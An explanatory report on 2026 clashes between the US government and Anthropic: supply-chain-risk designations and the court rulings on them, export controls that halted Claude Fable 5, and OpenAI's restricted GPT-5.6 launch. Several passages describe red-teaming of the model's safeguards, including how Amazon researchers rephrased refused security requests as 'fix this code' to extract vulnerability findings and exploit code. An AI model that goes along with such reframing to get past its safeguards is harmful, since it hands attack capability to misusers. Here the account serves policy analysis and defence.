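On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

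Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March under two statutes that define the risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, the military part of the federal code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader, covering sabotage and similar acts by "any person" and the risk that such a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Both statutes required him to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available.

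Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit, because the statute lets a notified company petition that court within 60 days (Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), and challenged the rest in California. Section 3252 bars court review when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons, but according to an analysis on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Anthropic had several ways around this bar, and the California court heard the case.

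### The case for and against the designation

In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. The government later conceded that the company has no such access once a model is running on military systems. The Pentagon can still make the more modest case that commanders need to know a tool will respond, and that a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks may leave them without it at a bad moment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

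At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supply-risk designation goes further because it also limits what contractors can use and signals to other customers that the company is a security threat. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

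On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising them, and the Fifth by denying it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk, and that the section gave Hegseth no power to ban all dealings between contractors and the company. The government's lawyers had read the designation more narrowly than Hegseth's post, telling the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

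Some of Lin's strongest evidence came from the Pentagon's own conduct, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the FASCSA designation, which a panel upheld by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing the financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive. He reasoned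 that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). He also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of Amodei's public advocacy.

The two rulings are consistent on what the statutes mean. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive. The court decided only that FASCSA does not. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the facts, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day and gave largely the same reasons for them. Lin found retaliation, while Katsas found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and its exclusion.

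The judges also drew different conclusions from small incidents. Lin described how a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and how Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The majority in Washington cited refusals to government users as evidence that the model might fail the military.

Katsas's reading of "manipulate" seems too broad. Every developer decides during training what its model will and will not do, so on this reading any developer could be a supply chain risk if the Secretary disliked the result. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a similar point in dissent, writing that contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation, and that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks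 whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills would now be a risk too.

Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, backed Anthropic's request for another hearing. They argued that developers would have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for safeguards it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

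On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take this one because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December there were no reports of a decision. The government was also expected to appeal against Lin's August ruling in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

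For now, the Pentagon can use FASCSA to keep Anthropic out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling removed the legal basis for the wider ban. Neither designation stops Anthropic from releasing a model to the public, although developers that have seen what happened to Anthropic may be more willing to delay a release when officials ask.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies produce things. The president can require them to fill defence orders before other customers' orders and, under some conditions, can allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.

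Hegseth's threat in February to use the Act went further than Biden's reporting duty, which rested on the same law, because it would have forced Anthropic to supply Claude on terms the company had rejected. Lin remarked that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, only days before Hegseth designated it a threat. The legal outcome is uncertain. Commerce's rules on priority orders let a supplier reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model, since the limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

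The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to halting a release. In theory, a president could allocate so much of a developer's computing capacity to defence work that little remained for the public, but no administration has tried this with an AI model.

### The powers compared

| Power | What it can reach | How fast it acts | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence letter under section 1758 | Controlled technology sent abroad or released to foreigners in the United States; experts doubt that it reaches remote use | Within hours; Anthropic had 90 minutes | The developer and perhaps customers, mostly on constitutional grounds or for a clear excess of power |
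| Military-intelligence rule | Items and support for military-intelligence bodies in certain countries | At once for users the company knows about; by letter for others | The same people, on the same narrow grounds |
| Section 3252 designation | A supplier's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | At once, after internal consultation, a written finding and notice to Congress | The supplier, in a district court; the statute limits review in some cases |
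| FASCSA designation | A supplier's products in an agency's systems and its contractors' work for it | At once if the agency finds an urgent need; the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal | The supplier, in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice |
| Defense Production Act | A company's production and the order in which it serves customers | Untested for AI models | The company, in federal court |

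## Why did Washington halt Claude Fable 5 three days after its release?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and switched it off late on Friday, 12 June. That Thursday, Amazon had told senior officials that its researchers could get past some of the model's safeguards. Officials pressed Anthropic to take the model down, and the company answered that the finding was minor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then imposed export controls. Most details of the calls come from unnamed people on both sides, who disagree about what officials asked for and whether Anthropic refused.

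### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Instead of answering requests on subjects such as hacking, biology and chemistry, Fable 5 sent them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic releases public version of its most powerful AI model*.

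According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry has narrower weaknesses, and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people using them, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to help.

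Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment, according to The Straits Times. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and the government had not objected. Officials quoted in the press did not confirm either version. There was also no procedure for approving a model, since Executive Order 14409 was a week old and its framework was not ready until August. Perhaps the testers raised no concerns and Anthropic took that as consent, while the officials who acted on 12 June did not feel bound by it.

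Administration officials claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But the order's review was voluntary and did not yet exist, so it is hard to see what duty the company had broken.

### The argument over Mythos customers

Officials already distrusted Anthropic over who could use Mythos. Some weeks before the Fable launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), *The Washington Post* reported the additions. The newspaper also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

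The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls around then, after learning of the foreign firm's access. A source close to Anthropic denied that a threat had been needed, saying the company cut the firm off when asked. Either way, export controls were under discussion before anyone in government had heard of a jailbreak, which helps explain how Lutnick could issue an unprecedented order about a day after Amazon's warning.

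### Amazon's warning, 11 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the days after its launch. They used a series of prompts to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic what they had found, according to Herrera and Nolan.

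According to two sources familiar with Amazon, the warning reached the government almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

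Other accounts make the warning look less casual. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, though the article does not name them or describe their concerns. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often consult the company on security risks and that it does not share the details.

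Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked about it in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He credited the government's own evaluation of the model and said that such work belonged to CAISI. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported on 30 June that CAISI's researchers considered both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong. That would be odd if CAISI had found something serious, though the description is Anthropic's paraphrase, and the researchers may have reached their view after the order.

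### Friday, 12 June

The two sides disagree about when the talks began. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Senior White House officials gave Politico a similar account for its 13 June reconstruction and called the export controls a last resort.

An Anthropic source instead described a call at 1 pm Eastern time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that officials had not previously mentioned such a threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's calls were about an ordinary safety bug and officials first called it a national security threat at 1 pm.

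The 90 minutes ended at about 2:30 pm, but the calls continued. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass rather than a full jailbreak. Bessent told him directly that he was making a bad decision, according to Politico.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm. The letter took effect immediately, so the 90-minute deadline came from the earlier call. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5, while Anthropic's less powerful models stayed online.

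Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The two accounts differ on these points, and records of the calls would settle most of them.

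### The terms of the letter

The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" for any export or transfer of the two models until further notice. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter covered every "foreign person", which the export rules define as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the US.

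Lutnick offered few facts to support his stated reason, the risk that the models would be diverted to foreign military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and Anthropic complained that he had not given specific details of the danger. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the public record of what the models can do does give the finding some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

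Officials mostly discussed a different issue with the press. David Sacks, who still advised the president on AI, wrote in a 13 June post that a partner both sides trusted had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

The two reasons are compatible. A foreign intelligence service could open an account under a false name and use the jailbreak to get hacking help that Fable is supposed to refuse. But the jailbreak does not explain the order's scope. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to selected partners. The earlier argument over Mythos customers better explains its inclusion. The order also left American citizens free to use Fable, although an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

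Lutnick probably cited exports as the reason because his strongest power was over them. Commerce has no general authority to recall software with weak safeguards.

Anonymous sources also gave two other reasons. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). If that was the aim, no fix by Anthropic could have satisfied the government that Friday. One person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). Semafor could not establish who the group was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese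 access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. The evidence for this claim is too thin to give it much weight.

### Why Americans lost the models too

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but complying would have required it to know the nationality of every user, including the employees of its business customers. A bank in Ohio could keep its account but could not let an analyst on a work visa use it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Facing threatened criminal penalties and no grace period, it shut off access for everyone.

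Location is easier to check than nationality. Anthropic already barred access from inside China, so it could probably have cut off users abroad and kept most people in the United States connected. The deemed-export rule made that impossible because it covers foreigners inside the United States. Lutnick explicitly included that rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from it because of the effect on American business.

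Officials may not have minded that the order made the model unavailable to everyone, though it did not explicitly require this. They had spent the day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users. Sacks wrote afterwards that he hoped Fable could return to "general release" once Anthropic had fixed the problem, wording that would also suit a product recall.

### Was the company reckless?

A senior administration official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability and said it had damaged trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another official told Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. But every developer knows this about every model it releases, so the same charge would apply to all of them. Anthropic made the same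 point, writing that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

The more serious charge is that Anthropic refused on Friday to resolve the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's position from the start was that this was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused. Neither source spoke on the record, but Sacks did, and he also said Amodei had refused.

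Anthropic wrote, as part of its defence, that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. That is a fair complaint about procedure, but Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding, and on Friday Anthropic's executives were able to argue about the jailbreak in detail. By the time the company published its statement, it had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

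Anthropic said the flaws were simple and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic said its classifiers deliberately block some harmless security work as a margin of safety, and that Amazon's prompts had unlocked only work within that margin, not the dangerous capabilities the classifiers are meant to block.

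Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

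These tests show that the particular results were unremarkable, but not that the same method would have failed on harder targets, and an official who heard about the method on Thursday night had good reason to ask whether it would. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had itself decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous to release, so if users could easily get around the safeguards, the public version might be dangerous as well. Anthropic's publicity made that worry more natural. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote of a company that keeps describing its product as a munition (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

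On balance, Anthropic seems to have been right about the jailbreak. It was less persuasive in negotiations because it asked alarmed officials to accept its judgement of its own product within a few hours. Critics suspected another motive for the order. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, wrote that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and there is no direct evidence of one, although the order came less than four months after the president banned the company from federal agencies.

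### Where the talks broke down

Evidence was less of an obstacle than Anthropic's complaint suggests, because by Friday afternoon both sides were already arguing about how serious Amazon's finding was. Amodei could call it "narrow" and Bessent could call it "dangerous", but neither could point to a test that the other accepted. Anthropic later acknowledged that developers had no common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one.

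The 90-minute deadline made this worse. According to Sacks, Anthropic could have fixed the jailbreak or withdrawn the model. But Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, and the one that eventually satisfied officials took until the end of June. Anthropic could only switch the models off before the deadline, so the offer to let it fix the problem was of little use unless officials were willing to wait.

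Trust also mattered, and officials discussed it more openly than the technology. "They screwed us," one told Axios. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the halt would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. That suggests a quick concession might have prevented the halt, even without proof that the jailbreak was dangerous, and that the government was partly punishing the company's attitude.

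The lack of an intermediate step looks like the main failure, because one would have made the other problems easier to manage. Anthropic could perhaps have widened its classifiers for a few days to block nearly all security work, which would have annoyed programmers, while CAISI tried Amazon's method on harder targets. It could also have paused Fable over the weekend in return for a written test for bringing it back. No account of the calls mentions either proposal. Officials variously described their request as a pause, a fix or a withdrawal, but none mentioned an end date. To Anthropic, a voluntary pause with no end date would have looked much like the order it received at 5:21 pm, but without a legal document to challenge.

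## How were the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lifted?

The export controls applied until further notice, so Anthropic had to find out in meetings what would satisfy the government, which took 18 days. Commerce let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and removed the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day with a stricter classifier.

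### The first week

Amodei phoned Lutnick on the night of 12 June, after realising the order would force Anthropic to take both models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If the official is right, Lutnick wanted Americans to lose access too, although his letter restricted only foreigners.

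Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, led most of the talks that followed. He spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Sarah Heck, the company's head of external affairs, also spoke to Lutnick, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson described many virtual meetings with officials about specific security issues (China Daily, 2026).

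On Monday 15 June, the two sides held working meetings at the Commerce Department. Anthropic flew in Logan Graham, who runs its red-teaming of frontier models, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Researchers from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office met with them. Cairncross did not take part, and Lutnick joined remotely from the G7 summit in Evian, France.

The meetings ended with the controls still in place. Anthropic repeated that officials were exaggerating the problem, while officials still believed that users could bypass Fable's safeguards and use Mythos's hacking capabilities. According to WIRED, the White House had asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities before the order, and the agency had concluded that the safeguards could be removed.

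Commerce was willing to bring Fable back for consumers, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. Anthropic maintained that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so by its own account it could never have met this condition if taken literally. The two sides needed a lower standard that officials could defend, and they took two more weeks to agree on one.

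Trump had lunch with Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 on 17 June. He said the talks were "going fine", and Lutnick repeated the phrase, according to Quartz (2026). But people familiar with the talks said Amodei had taken a hands-off role, which reduced friction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models*. A source told Axios that Amodei had never stepped aside for someone else, and that Brown's contribution was technical because he could go through how the models behaved under stress, line by line, with government specialists. The calls on 12 June had produced no test that both sides accepted, so bringing in an engineer was probably an improvement.

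### The open letter

Press reports give different totals for the cybersecurity experts' open letter supporting Anthropic because it gained signatures quickly. It had 42 when iTnews covered it in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 on the evening of Sunday 14 June. By Monday there were more than 100, according to Ortutay's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026), and SC Media also reported more than 100, with the list still growing. The figure of more than 80 therefore comes from an early count.

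Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led the group. Other signatories worked at companies such as Adobe, Nvidia, Sophos and Zoom. They argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that Chinese models were only months behind, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Some disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but they jointly asked for an open and scientific process.

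According to Katie Moussouris, one of the signatories, the Amazon researchers asked the models to review code for security issues, using both open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not block such requests without making the model worse at repairing software.

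She had a good point about the downside, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and a classifier cannot easily tell whether the person asking maintains the code or wants to attack someone who uses it. The claim that the models were not uniquely good is weaker. Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so the signatories were defending the company partly by disputing its description of its own product.

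No account of the talks credits the letter with changing an official's mind. CAISI and the NSA later rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and the experts did not get the open process they wanted. The letter may still have made a long shutdown harder to defend in public.

Members of Congress and allied governments applied pressure too. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked for details of the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether rival companies should expect similar treatment (Duncan, *The Washington Post*, 2026). European officials complained that their access now depended on decisions in Washington.

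### Who could block a deal?

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global. Lifting them involved far more people, with Commerce's teams leading technical discussions that included the NSA, Cairncross, the White House science office and Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer. One source told Axios that officials had held scores of meetings and involved many more agencies than a single technical problem would seem to need.

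Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington hoping to prove that they had solved the problem and were only fine-tuning. CAISI and the NSA told them the changes were not good enough, a US official told Axios. Anthropic made further fixes, and each agency head approved them in turn.

These agencies had a veto in practice, though no published rule gave them one. In late June, a US official said Commerce wanted the whole administration to agree before it made a decision. Lutnick could probably have acted alone, since he had imposed the controls without a review, but he had good reasons to wait. Commerce knows less about hacking than the NSA does, and if he had acted alone and someone had misused Fable soon after its return, he would have taken all the blame.

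The halt was therefore much easier to start than to end. Lutnick could impose it within hours on the president's instructions, but to get it lifted, Anthropic had to satisfy every agency that had joined the discussion. It is less clear how often agencies withheld approval. The account of CAISI and the NSA rejecting the fixes comes from one unnamed official, who had an interest in showing that the government had been thorough.

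### The partial lifting, 26 June

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, including large companies and government agencies, and for their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the main passages.

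Lutnick also removed the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees. For two weeks, they had needed licences to work with the models that the government wanted repaired.

The order of events makes sense if officials were judging customers as well as software. Commerce could check a list of 100 institutions, and a bank or federal agency has little reason to jailbreak a model that already does most of what it wants. Fable was open to anyone with an account, so officials had to rely on its classifiers. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable, though people close to the talks told Semafor that the two sides were moving towards releasing it.

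The annex also shows that Commerce could write a narrow exemption for foreign employees once it had a list of institutions it trusted. It had approved a list of Mythos customers before the order and could perhaps have used that list on 12 June. But by then officials were unhappy about the customers Anthropic had added, and several of Anthropic's partners were abroad.

### The new classifier and the full lifting

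Commerce removed the remaining controls on Tuesday 30 June. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). The word "approve" is striking because four weeks earlier Trump had signed an order that rejected mandatory preclearance for AI models. Gold noted that neither side had explained what had changed in the model. Anthropic explained the change in its post about the redeployment, but Commerce does not seem to have published an explanation.

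Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block more harmless requests than any earlier model's did. The new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

This also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so the tradeoff is hard to judge. For example, if 1,000 of a million daily debugging requests use the technique, a classifier that catches 99% of them blocks 990. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the other requests, it stops nearly 10,000 legitimate ones. Anthropic's real figures may be much better or worse than these.

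The 99% figure also covers only one technique, and an attacker could try another. Anthropic opened a programme to collect new jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic is the main source for CAISI's conclusion that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong, and the government does not appear to have published the results. The closest official statements are Lutnick's comment about "appropriate safeguards", which concerned trusted partners using Mythos, and his post about approving Fable. Neither mentions the old safeguards.

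Anthropic's version is hard to reconcile with an official's statement to Axios that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted a particular gap closed, which would be a normal result for a security test. But if the old safeguards were as strong as Anthropic reports, the case for taking the model away from everyone looks weaker. CAISI has not publicly commented on Anthropic's paraphrase of its view.

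### What Anthropic promised

When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign its own staff to help test them. It also said it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for independent testing, send its threat reports to the government before publishing them, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump's June order created. Finally, it committed research teams and computing capacity to joint work with the government, and offered to help write a voluntary industry standard.

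Anthropic acknowledged that the list combined existing work with new proposals. It had been giving the government models to test since 2024. The main additions seem to be the dedicated staff and computing capacity, and testing of the safeguards along with the model. Anthropic gave no amounts or dates, and it did not promise to delay a launch if the testers objected.

Lutnick may have understood the commitment more broadly than Anthropic's public list describes it. In his 26 June letter, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The list covers testing before a release but not the decision to release. If officials believe they now have a say in that decision, the two sides could have the same argument over the next model.

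The government conceded less than Anthropic did. It lifted the controls but did not publish a standard for reimposing them, promise not to reimpose them, or accept Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor. Anthropic still had strong reasons to settle. It had filed confidentially to go public, and open hostility from Washington could have hurt the offering, as Bove (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Investors would also have worried that officials might shut off the company's best product again.

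### What changed after 18 days?

For most customers, Fable 5 changed only slightly, blocking a few more requests than before. It returned worldwide through Anthropic's own services, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Mythos 5 was not fully restored, although Bove described the result as a return to the situation before the order. On the day the controls ended, only a set of American organisations had it back, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to add the other domestic and foreign partners. Officials thus kept influence over the customer list after the legal requirement had ended. Two days after the relaunch, Axios still had no date for when Anthropic's models would reach allied countries.

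*Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that the restrictions were a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. The restrictions may have helped officials learn to work together, but the administration kept secret the framework it finished a few weeks later, so another developer could not use the Fable case to work out what officials would accept.

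Relations improved. In September, Lutnick said in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) that the administration trusted Anthropic and that "they've done what we asked." The government has not published its requests, the tests that CAISI and the NSA ran, or the reason they rejected the first fixes and accepted the later ones. It is also unknown whether Amazon's technique would have worked on harder targets.

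The settlement did not clearly address the danger Lutnick had cited on 12 June, that foreign military-intelligence agencies would use the models. A list of approved institutions reduces that risk for Mythos. But Anthropic announced no new checks on the identity or nationality of Fable's users, so a foreign agency could still open an account under a false name.

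## What happens when a developer agrees to hold back a model?

On 26 June 2026, the day Commerce let the first American institutions back onto Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 customers. It had planned to open them to everyone, but officials asked for a smaller launch, without issuing a legal order like the one Anthropic had received two weeks earlier. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

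### The request

The series has three models. Sol is the strongest, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI said it had spent a month describing them to federal officials, and Sam Altman discussed them at the White House in early June, according to Republic World's *OpenAI's New GPT-5.6 Models Are Here*. The company expected some pushback, perhaps a staggered launch, but not a fixed limit of around 20 partners, each of which officials would approve individually.

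OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), describes the arrangement more mildly. At the government's request, OpenAI was starting with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing partners' names with the government is weaker than getting its approval for them. But in a staff memo obtained by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners*. The memo is probably more accurate, because Altman had little reason to exaggerate to his own employees how much control the company had given up.

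In the same announcement, OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the quickest way to a wide release, while helping officials write the framework for Trump's June order and a repeatable process for later models.

OpenAI also wrote, in the announcement's section on safeguards, that it chose a "phased release" partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use Sol or combine it with other tools. But Altman's post that day makes it hard to believe that the small launch was the company's own precaution. He called the limited preview "bad news" and contrasted it with "the open access launch we were planning on", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. OpenAI may have planned some phasing anyway, but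 evidently not a limit of 20 customers.

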